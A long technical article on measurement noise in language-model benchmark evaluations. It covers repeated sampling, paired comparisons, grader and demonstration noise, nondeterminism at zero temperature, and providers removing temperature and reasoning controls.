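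Choosing the best temperature for each number of attempts on the test questions makes the scores slightly too high, because the choice partly fits chance results. Orly and colleagues checked this by choosing the temperature with one question left out, scoring the model on that question, and repeating this for every question. For Mistral 7B with 24 attempts, the score fell from 52.9% to 51.9%.

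## How many times to repeat each question

A model's benchmark score is noisy for two reasons. Prediction noise arises because the model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Data noise arises because the benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. Drawing more answers per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise, so repetition helps most when prediction noise is large relative to data noise.

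### Splitting the variance

Statisticians measure noise as variance. Its square root, the standard error, is the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model answers each of N questions n times, the variance of its average score is

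Var(score) = (V_data + V_pred/n) / N

V_data is the variance of the success rate p across questions, and V_pred is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single answer to a given question. Adding questions shrinks both terms, while adding answers per question shrinks only the second.

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V_data 1/12 and V_pred 1/6. The last column gives the standard error for a test with 100 questions:

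| Answers per question (n) | V_data + V_pred/n | Reduction in variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | – | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 1/6 | one third | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 1/8 | one half | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 1/9 | five ninths | 3.3 points |
| No limit | 1/12 | two thirds | 2.9 points |

Asking 200 questions once each would give a standard error of 3.5 points, the same as asking 100 questions four times each, and would need half as many answers.

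Evaluators sometimes treat repeated answers as if each came from a new question. With ten answers to each of 100 questions, this mistake gives a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 3.2. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect with 16 models that attempted 99 recent programming problems five times each. The resulting intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for describing performance on those 99 problems alone.

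The right interval therefore depends on what the score should describe. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduces the guide NIST AI 800-3 (2026) and distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions of that kind. For benchmark accuracy, V_data drops out of the formula, and enough repetition can remove nearly all the noise. Most evaluators want to draw conclusions about generalized accuracy, where data noise remains.

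NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On results from 22 language models, this method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It can also reveal differences between tests with the same average score. A group of models scored about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading tables and judging logical arguments. On the table task, their results were more consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more between questions.

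### Setting the temperature to zero

An ideal model has no prediction noise at T = 0, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. He gives two examples with true/false questions. At T = 1, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first example and from 1/3 to 1 in the second. At T = 0, every success rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0.

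| | First example, T = 1 | First example, T = 0 | Second example, T = 1 | Second example, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| V_data | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/27 | 3/16 |
| V_pred | 1/6 | 0 | 5/27 | 0 |
| Total with one answer | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 3/16 |

In the first example, T = 0 triples the variance between questions and leaves the total variance unchanged. When every answer scores 0 or 1, the total variance with one answer per question is always s(1 − s), where s is the expected score, so temperature can change the total only by changing s. Setting T = 0 turns prediction noise into data noise, so averaging several answers per question can no longer reduce it. In the second example the total falls a little, but only because the expected score has moved from 2/3 to 3/4, so the evaluator is measuring a different quantity.

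Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

There are still good reasons to test at T = 0. If people will use the model at that setting, its score there is the one that matters, and Miller makes an exception for this case. Generating one greedy answer per question also takes much less computation than generating ten sampled ones. An ideal system would reproduce the score exactly, which is useful for checking whether a software change has altered the results, but real systems vary somewhat even at T = 0 for hardware-related reasons. For questions that need only a letter, scoring by answer probabilities removes prediction noise without changing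 the temperature.

### Comparing two models question by question

Evaluators usually want to know whether one model is better than another, and data noise matters much less for that. If both models answer the same questions, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and much of this effect cancels out in the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by computing the difference on each question first and then averaging. Its variance is

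Var(difference) = (V_diff + V_pred,A/n + V_pred,B/n) / N

V_diff is the variance, between questions, of the gap between the two models' success rates. It is small when the models find the same questions hard. In Miller's example, the success rates of both models are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then halves the data variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller prints 1/9, a reduction of one third, but his formula gives 1/12.)

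Wang applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that prediction noise was usually larger than the data noise that remained. He illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
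| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work so well together because they remove different kinds of noise. The figures fit a simple case in which data noise and prediction noise each make up half of the variance and the two models have nearly the same success rate on every question. In that case, averaging removes the prediction noise and pairing removes the data noise. Either method alone halves the variance, which reduces the standard error by only 29% and lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8.

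On MATH-500, data noise typically produced less than half as much standard error as prediction noise. It produced about a sixth as much in a comparison of two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Repeating each question therefore helps most when researchers compare two versions of one model.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb for published scores based on one answer per question. When two models have similar accuracy, the standard error of their paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score, √(s(1 − s)/N), where s is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. Two models that solve about 60% of 500 questions would need to differ by roughly 4.3 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The rule is less accurate on multiple-choice tests where models score close to guessing.

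With enough answers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on each of 100 true/false questions. Asking each question many times can show that the second model is better, but taking a majority vote over those answers would raise both models' accuracy to 100%. The evaluator still has to decide how large a difference matters.

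### When new questions are worth more than new answers

Repetition makes the score of a single model only slightly more precise, much less than it does for a comparison, because differences in difficulty between questions don't cancel out. In Zhou and colleagues' test, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval around the score by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. On about 80% of the problems, models passed all five attempts or failed all five, so there was little prediction noise to average away. The models answered at a fairly low temperature, 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues caution that repetition could help more at the higher temperatures common in pass@k tests.

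If a benchmark has unused questions, an evaluator should usually ask those before repeating any. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, on MMLU, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of calls on more questions and, once those ran out, on differently worded prompts. An evaluator also need not repeat every question equally often. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divided 1,100 outputs between new LiveCodeBench tasks and repeats of selected ones. Compared with uniform random sampling, their method narrowed the interval in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6%.

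New questions add less information when they resemble the old ones. GSM-Symbolic produces many variants of a school mathematics problem by changing the details in a template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that a score on 100 of these problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each came from a different template, but 9.2 points when there were ten variants from each of ten templates. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

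Answers within such a group tend to be right or wrong together, and evaluators can account for this with clustered standard errors. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, this correction raised Miller's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The correction is unreliable when there are very few groups.

### Tests with thirty questions

Prediction noise is large on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran open reasoning models ten times each on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. DeepScaleR-1.5B, the version with reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6. (The paper's text mentions standard deviations of up to 15 points, but independent answers to 30 questions should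 not produce more than about 9. The larger figures are probably gaps between the best and worst runs.)

If an evaluator had run each model once, DeepScaleR's average lead of 8.3 points would have disappeared or reversed about one time in six. Running each model ten times instead of once reduces the standard error of the lead on these 30 problems from 8.2 to 2.6 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. When they applied this standard to several models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR showed clear gains across benchmarks. The OpenRS models showed no significant improvement in the rerun, despite earlier reports of 10 to 15% improvements on some tests.

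Even with ten runs, a score may be an imprecise estimate of accuracy on other problems of the same kind. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, an expected score of 28.7% on 30 questions implies a total standard error of 8.3 points with one run. Because standard errors combine as squares, removing the 4.8 points of prediction noise leaves about 6.7 points of data noise. Ten runs reduce the total only to about 6.9 points, and a thousand runs would not bring it below 6.7.

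Pass@k can be noisier than pass@1 when both are computed from the same answers. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 16 evaluations of one model on AIME 2024, each with eight answers per question. The standard deviation was 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 for pass@8. Pass@8 is so noisy here because it is computed from only eight answers per question, and drawing many more would make it steadier.

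The usual error bars are also unreliable on small tests. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small benchmarks with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. It assumes one answer per question, so it is not suitable for pooled repeated answers.

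### Agent tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and a small difference at the start can change every later step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified, each in two agent programs and at two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Across combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

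Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate variation between runs, and it sharply lowered one model's score. In one agent program, Qwen3-32B's standard deviation was 0.7 points at T = 0.6 and 1.2 at T = 0, although ten runs are too few to show that the noise increased. In the same program, DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% at T = 1 to 20.4% at T = 0.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such difference to a change in wording. In two runs at T = 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug and then phrased its next sentence differently. In the first run, it then searched one file, put its repair in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

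They calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs two runs per agent to detect a five-point difference 80% of the time, nine for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. These counts account only for prediction noise, so they apply to comparing the agents on those 500 tasks. To claim that one agent is also better at other software repairs, an evaluator has to account for data noise too.

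When a comparison uses only a few tasks, one result can decide it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks, with a lead of 0.300 on one of them. If the overall score is a plain average, that task alone contributed 0.060, so the other configuration was slightly ahead across the other four. Each configuration ran on the group three times, and averaging the repeats within each task left five paired observations, not fifteen, because repeating a task does not create a new one.

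Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or fails unpredictably. Two agents can both average 70% if one always solves the same 70% of tasks and the other solves every task 70% of the time. The first has only data noise and the second only prediction noise. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers who ran each task five times, points out that developers can investigate a fixed set of failures, whereas unpredictable failures make an agent hard to rely on. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an office task in one run and 0.10 in another.

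### Noise from the choice of demonstrations

If every question comes with the same demonstrations, a lucky or unlucky choice shifts the whole score. More questions and more answers do not average this shift away. When an evaluator divides the answers among d different sets of demonstrations, the variance is roughly

V_demo/d + (V_data + V_pred/n) / N

where V_demo is the variance of the average score between sets. Suppose the choice of set has a standard deviation of 3 points and everything else has a standard error of 1 point. One set gives a total of 3.2 points and five sets give 1.7, even if the total number of answers stays the same.

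Several experiments suggest that V_demo can be large:

- *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of matching software requirements to related documents, tested five random sets of demonstrations and ran each five times. Performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08, and some sets did worse than no demonstrations.
- In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025), whether one demonstration beat none depended on which example the researchers drew.
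- *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) compared ways of choosing demonstrations for finding security flaws. Random choice varied most. In one case, the share of flaws that a Qwen model found averaged 42% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points.

A simple remedy is to redraw the demonstrations several times and report the average. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) does this with four random draws for every version of the model it tests. In a paired comparison, both models should be given the same sets of demonstrations, so that a set that lowers both scores has less effect on the difference between them.

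### Noise from a grading model

When a language model grades the answers, its verdicts also add noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four models grade the same saved answers ten times at T = 0. On Arena-Hard, where the grader chooses the better of two replies, the share of verdicts that flipped between runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to as much as 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The flips were concentrated in close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed.

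Most of this noise averaged out in Gemini's rankings of ten models, and the same models filled its top places in all ten runs. But four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because the benchmarks contained too few prompts. The two Claude Sonnet graders were less stable. In about half of the pairs of runs, the two runs placed different models in the top three or top five. Ayyagari recommends grading at least five times, but repeated grading cannot resolve close rankings when the uncertainty comes from having too few prompts.

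A higher grading temperature mostly adds noise to individual verdicts. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking at T = 0.7, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated marks, depending on the grader. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the temperature increased the variance of single marks about tenfold, but the average marks ranked the replies almost as well as at the lower temperature. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports nearly the same average marking error on structured questions at T = 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

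The case for T = 0 is stronger for a grader than for the model under test, because the evaluator is not trying to measure the grader's usual behaviour. But a low temperature can hide the grader's uncertainty. A grader that accepts a borderline answer 60% of the time at T = 1 may accept it every time at T = 0.

Repeated grading does not correct a grader's bias. The models that graded essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* gave consistent marks, but each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that graders agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time at temperature 1 and with other graders 76% of the time. A second grading model may therefore reveal more than further runs of the first. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, repeated its grading ten times and found that small differences between models can also be within the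 grader's own noise.

If an evaluator draws n answers per question and grades each answer g times, grading noise adds V_grade/(n × g) inside the brackets of the variance formula. Drawing a new answer and grading it once reduces both prediction noise and grading noise, while grading an old answer again reduces only grading noise. Repeated grading therefore makes sense mainly when generating an answer takes much more compute than grading it, as with long agent tasks.

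### Choosing n from a pilot run

An evaluator can estimate the sizes of these noises from a small trial and then calculate how many answers the full test needs. For two models that answer the same questions, the procedure is as follows:

1. Decide on the smallest difference that would matter, δ.
2. Draw at least two or three answers per question from each model on a random sample of questions, using the temperature and prompt of the final test. If the questions come in groups, sample whole groups.
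3. Estimate each model's V_pred. For a question with c correct answers out of n, compute n/(n − 1) × (c/n) × (1 − c/n), and average the results over all questions. Three correct answers out of four give 4/3 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 0.25.
4. Compute the difference between the two models' success rates on each question, and take the variance of these differences. Then subtract V_pred,A/n and V_pred,B/n, because chance in the pilot answers has inflated the variance. The result is V_diff.
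5. Find the smallest n for which 2.8 × √((V_diff + V_pred,A/n + V_pred,B/n)/N) is no larger than δ.

With a factor of 2.8, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The thresholds in Wang's HumanEval table use a factor of 1.96, so a test would detect a true difference equal to the threshold only about half the time.

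Suppose a pilot with four answers per question gives a V_pred of 0.10 for each model, and the observed differences have a variance of 0.08. Subtracting 0.10/4 = 0.025 for each model leaves a V_diff of 0.03. On a test with 500 questions, the evaluator needs eight answers per question from each model to detect a three-point difference. A two-point difference can't be detected on this test, however many answers are sampled, because the data noise alone is too large. Detecting it would take at least 588 questions with any number of answers, and 1,000 questions would be enough with ten answers each.

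The next table applies the same formula to Miller's example of two models with evenly spread success rates and a correlation of 0.5. It gives the smallest difference, in points, that the test would detect 80% of the time:

| Questions (N) | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, as on AIME | 33.0 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| 198, as on GPQA-Diamond | 12.9 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
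| 1,000 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Miller puts the smallest detectable difference on 198 questions at 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. He calculates these figures with a V_diff of 1/9, although his formula gives 1/12. The detectable difference can be smaller for models that are more alike, because their V_diff is smaller.

The pilot should use the results on individual questions, not just the overall score of each run. For 100 questions answered five times each, Wang found that an estimate of prediction noise from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of one from the individual questions. Even with question-level results, a small pilot gives only a rough value of n, so it is sensible to round up.

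For the score of a single model, the choice also depends on the cost of new questions. Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise result for a given budget comes from

n = √((V_pred / V_data) × (cost of a new question / cost of an answer))

If new questions cost nothing, one answer per question is best. On the programming problems tested, V_pred was about 0.28 times V_data, so a question that cost 100 times as much as an answer would justify about five answers. The exact number matters little near the optimum. If an evaluator chose five answers on that basis and questions turned out to be ten times cheaper, the interval would be only about 9% wider than with the best number of answers.

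## Settings that evaluators cannot fully control

In practice, language models often give different answers to the same request at T = 0, and evaluators who use commercial models can do little to prevent this. Since April 2026, they have also been unable to set the temperature on many of the newest models, and on some they can no longer turn off reasoning.

### Why T = 0 does not guarantee the same answer

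Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Every token score in a language model depends on a huge number of such additions.

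The order varies mainly because the load on the server varies, as Horace He and colleagues explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the model at that moment. The post rejects the common assumption that the order varies because parallel calculations on a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, since a model's computation usually contains no additions whose order depends on which calculation finishes first. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the post as adding that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

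A tiny rounding difference can change the whole answer under greedy decoding. If token C scores 2.000001 and token B scores 2.000000, a change of two millionths can put B first. The model then continues from B, and all the later text may differ. At T = 1 the same change would hardly matter, because the two tokens would be almost equally likely before and after it.

Chugh describes a test from the post in which Qwen3-235B produced 1,000 completions of one prompt at T = 0. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 1,000 completions included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

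### How much scores vary at T = 0

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) reported that ChatGPT could write different programs for the same task at T = 0. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this variation on benchmark scores in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They tested five models on four MMLU subjects and four BIG-Bench Hard tasks, running each test ten times at T = 0 with a fixed seed (the number that starts a random number generator). On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15% between the best and worst runs.

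These are some of their results with demonstrations, as percentages of the questions in each test:

| Model and test | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Correct in at least one run | Median accuracy | Correct in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, navigation | 46.0 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0.0 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 69.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76.0 | 89.0 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 |
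| Llama-3-70B, college mathematics | 0.0 | 25.0 | 85.0 | 54.5 | 22.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0.0 | 7.0 | 75.0 | 31.5 | 3.0 |

Atil and colleagues report gaps of around 70 points between what they call the best and worst possible accuracy. The best counts a question as correct if at least one of ten runs got it right (pass@10), and the worst only if all ten did. No single run came near either score. GPT-4o got 44% of the college mathematics questions right every time and 12% wrong every time, so its result varied on the other 44%. If it had an independent 50% chance on each of those, single runs would have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the best and worst of ten would typically differ by about ten points, which agrees with the differences between actual runs.

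Models varied more when they wrote longer answers, probably because each extra token is another chance for a near tie between candidate tokens. The hosting setup also mattered. Llama-3-8B, hosted by a commercial service, gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 22% of the college mathematics questions. When Atil and colleagues ran the model on their own GPUs, without the techniques that services use to save time, the results were identical across runs.

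Variation at T = 0 also depends on the task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the same work repeatedly at T = 0. On structured questions, most of them worth one or two marks, it gave 89 to 93% of the answers the same mark in all five runs. It did so for 91 to 97% at T = 0.4 and 0.8, so lowering the temperature to 0 did not make the marks more repeatable. At T = 0, none of the 60 sets of five essays received the same total in all six runs, and some totals varied by up to 15 marks out of 100. The model wrote only a number for both tasks, so longer output can't explain the difference. More likely, several marks are almost equally probable for an essay, and small rounding differences decide between them.

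Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Truths and A Lie?* that GPT-5.4's results varied as much at T = 0 as at T = 1. They had the model look for faults in 13 engineering requirements, 100 times at each of five temperatures. The requirements contained about 30 faults, and the share that the model found ranged from 20% to 50% at both T = 0 and T = 1, with a standard deviation of 8 to 9 percentage points at every temperature. The results would vary about as much if the model had an independent 35% chance of finding each fault in every run, which is a lot of variation for rounding differences to produce.

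Shefa and colleagues conclude that a low temperature does not guarantee repeatable results, but the temperature setting may have had no effect in their test. They sent their requests through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models. For at least one model, Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter ignores the temperature without returning an error, whereas sending the same setting directly to Anthropic causes one. GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off, so the setting may have worked in this test, but the equal results at T = 0 and T = 1 are a reason to check.

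### Making answers repeatable

Whoever runs the server can remove the variation by making the software split its sums the same way at every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built this method into SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In one test, 50 trials with Qwen3-8B produced 18 different outputs in the normal mode and one in the repeatable mode.

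The repeatable mode is slower because it cannot use some efficient ways of dividing the work. It took 34% longer on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original version. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. At release it did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

SGLang can also make random sampling repeatable. The software adds a random number g_i to each token's score after dividing by the temperature, and then takes the token with the highest total:

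chosen token = the i with the largest z_i/T + g_i, where g_i = −log(−log u_i)

The software uses a seed to calculate a number u_i between 0 and 1 for each token. It then adds −ln(−ln u_i) to the token's score divided by T, and chooses the token with the highest total. This method selects every token with exactly the probability that the temperature formula gives it, and repeating a request with the same seed always produces the same choice. For example, suppose C, B and A have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at T = 1, and the software adds 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4 to them. The totals are 2.2, 2.5 and 0.4, so the software chooses B.

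An evaluator with an open model can use a temperature of 1 and still let others reproduce the score exactly by fixing the random seeds. Repeating a request with the same seed gives the same answer, so measuring prediction noise requires a different seed for each of the n answers to a question.

### Temperature settings that no longer work

Customers of commercial services can change only the settings the provider offers. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 had no temperature setting, and neither did DeepSeek's reasoning model in the physics marking study. In 2026, Anthropic and Google also withdrew the setting.

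Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, and later models return an error if temperature, top-p or top-k is set to anything other than its default. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also sells access to these models, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the only values that model accepts, which are 1.0 for temperature and 0.99 for top-p. Users can also leave out either setting, but they cannot use top-k at all.

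Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that set the temperature, top-p or top-k, but ignore the values. Google says that future models will return an error instead. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the defaults for that model, released on July 21, 2026, as a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64.

According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.4 users can set temperature and top-p, or request token probabilities, only when the reasoning effort is "none". Evaluators can therefore score answers by the probabilities of the answer letters only at that setting. The default effort differs between models, so the same request may work on one and fail on another. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when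 the request doesn't mention reasoning, but GPT-5.5 rejects it.

Some newer OpenAI models have no "none" level for reasoning effort. OpenAI offered it for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only levels from low to max. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol also lacks it, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it. LiteLLM, a program that connects to many companies' models, warns that OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature.

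Anthropic and Google do not explain in their migration guides why they withdrew the settings. Google had already warned that low temperatures could make Gemini 3 loop, which may be part of the reason. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt, and adds that T = 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. For users who want more consistent answers, Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules. Such an instruction may well make the answers more alike, but it does not let evaluators vary the randomness of sampling while keeping the prompt the same.

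### Reasoning that users cannot turn off

Anthropic's newer models reason by default, and some always do. The table combines information from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, its guide to Opus 5 and AWS's *Adaptive thinking*:

| Model | Can the user turn reasoning off? | Default effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | High |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, at high effort or below | High |
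| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below | Medium |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | High |

The original Claude Fable 5 already rejected requests to turn reasoning off. A prompt instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from reasoning, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

At low effort, Claude models may skip reasoning on simple tasks. Evaluators cannot reliably measure the accuracy of direct answering this way, because they do not control which questions the model reasons about. If it answers the easy questions directly and reasons about the hard ones, its score will be higher than if it answered them all directly. Scoring only the questions it answered directly would also overstate its accuracy, because those are mostly the easy ones.

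Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash also return an error if the user has written the start of the model's answer. Greenblatt relied on this technique to make Claude answer immediately. The companies suggest using instructions or a fixed output format instead, but these control only the form of the final answer, so a model can still reason first.

Evaluators also cannot use Fable 5.2 for some experiments on what reasoning contributes. In one such experiment, Wang and colleagues removed a worked example after the model had reasoned with it in the prompt. If a user changes an earlier message in this way and sends Fable 5.2 its original reasoning back, Anthropic returns an error by default. Users can choose to drop the reasoning instead, but the experiment depends on keeping it.

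### The same request to a newer model

An evaluator can send the same request to two versions of a model and still test them under different settings, because their defaults differ. A request that does not mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Claude Opus 5. A request that does not mention effort runs at medium on Opus 5.5 and at high on Fable 5.2. These differences do not produce an error, so an evaluator can mistake the effect of extra reasoning for an improvement in the model.

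Setting the effort explicitly solves only part of this problem, because the levels change between versions. Anthropic says it changed how many tokens each level uses between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises users to test the levels again. Comparing two versions at "high" therefore does not hold the amount of reasoning constant. Earlier Claude models let users set a maximum number of reasoning tokens, but Opus 4.7 and later models reject that setting. Google likewise tells users of Gemini 3.6 Flash to replace the token budget with a named level.

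An old limit on output length can also become too low, because reasoning counts toward it. On Fable 5.2, a request with a low limit can run out of tokens before the model writes any visible text. Opus 4.7 also divides text into tokens differently from earlier models, and the same text can take up to 35% more tokens. A limit that used to allow 1,000 English words may now allow only about 740.

### What this does to old test procedures

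An evaluation program that always sends a temperature of 0 will stop with an error on Claude Opus 5. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores that setting and uses its default temperature of 1.0, so the program will finish normally and may record the results as greedy decoding. Three of the four code libraries that Epoch AI compared have a default temperature other than 1, so they would mislabel such a run unless their developers have changed them.

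Ignored settings can also lead to false findings. If someone tested Gemini 3.6 Flash at six temperatures, the six scores would differ only by chance, because all six runs would use the same settings. The tester could easily, but wrongly, conclude that temperature does not affect this model's accuracy.

Evaluators who know about the restrictions may still have to compare models at different settings. Shefa and colleagues compared ten models, using T = 0.7 where they could set the temperature and the default for the rest. When a model's temperature is fixed, evaluators can still sample many answers and calculate pass@1, pass@k or a majority vote. But they cannot choose the best temperature for the number of attempts, so the pass@k score may be lower than it would be at another temperature.

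### What evaluators can still do

Evaluators can check whether a setting works before they run an evaluation. For temperature, they can ask the model for a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, twenty times at T = 0 and twenty times at T = 1. The answers should be nearly all the same at T = 0 and more varied at T = 1. A model that gives its most common answer 30% of the time at T = 1 would almost never give it twenty times in a row. If the answers vary about as much at both temperatures, this suggests that the provider, or a service such as OpenRouter, ignores the setting. The check should reach the model through the same provider and services as the real evaluation.

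Evaluators can check whether an effort setting works by comparing the number of reasoning tokens at a low and a high level on the same questions. They should also use the token count to confirm that reasoning is off, because a model may reason without showing the text. According to AWS, newer Claude models return an empty field in place of the reasoning text by default.

Repeated runs are necessary even at T = 0, and they are the only way to measure prediction noise on models with a fixed temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* ran GPT-5 three times because the model's temperature could not be set. The success rate was close to 96% in each run, and the number of valid test cases was the same across runs for 33 of the 43 requirements. Runs on different days, or at different times of day, are more informative than runs in quick succession because they also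 cover changes in server load.

Evaluators should save the exact model name, the date, the service they used and every default setting that applied. They should also save the number of reasoning tokens in each answer so that, if a later version scores higher at the same effort level, they can check whether it also reasoned for longer.

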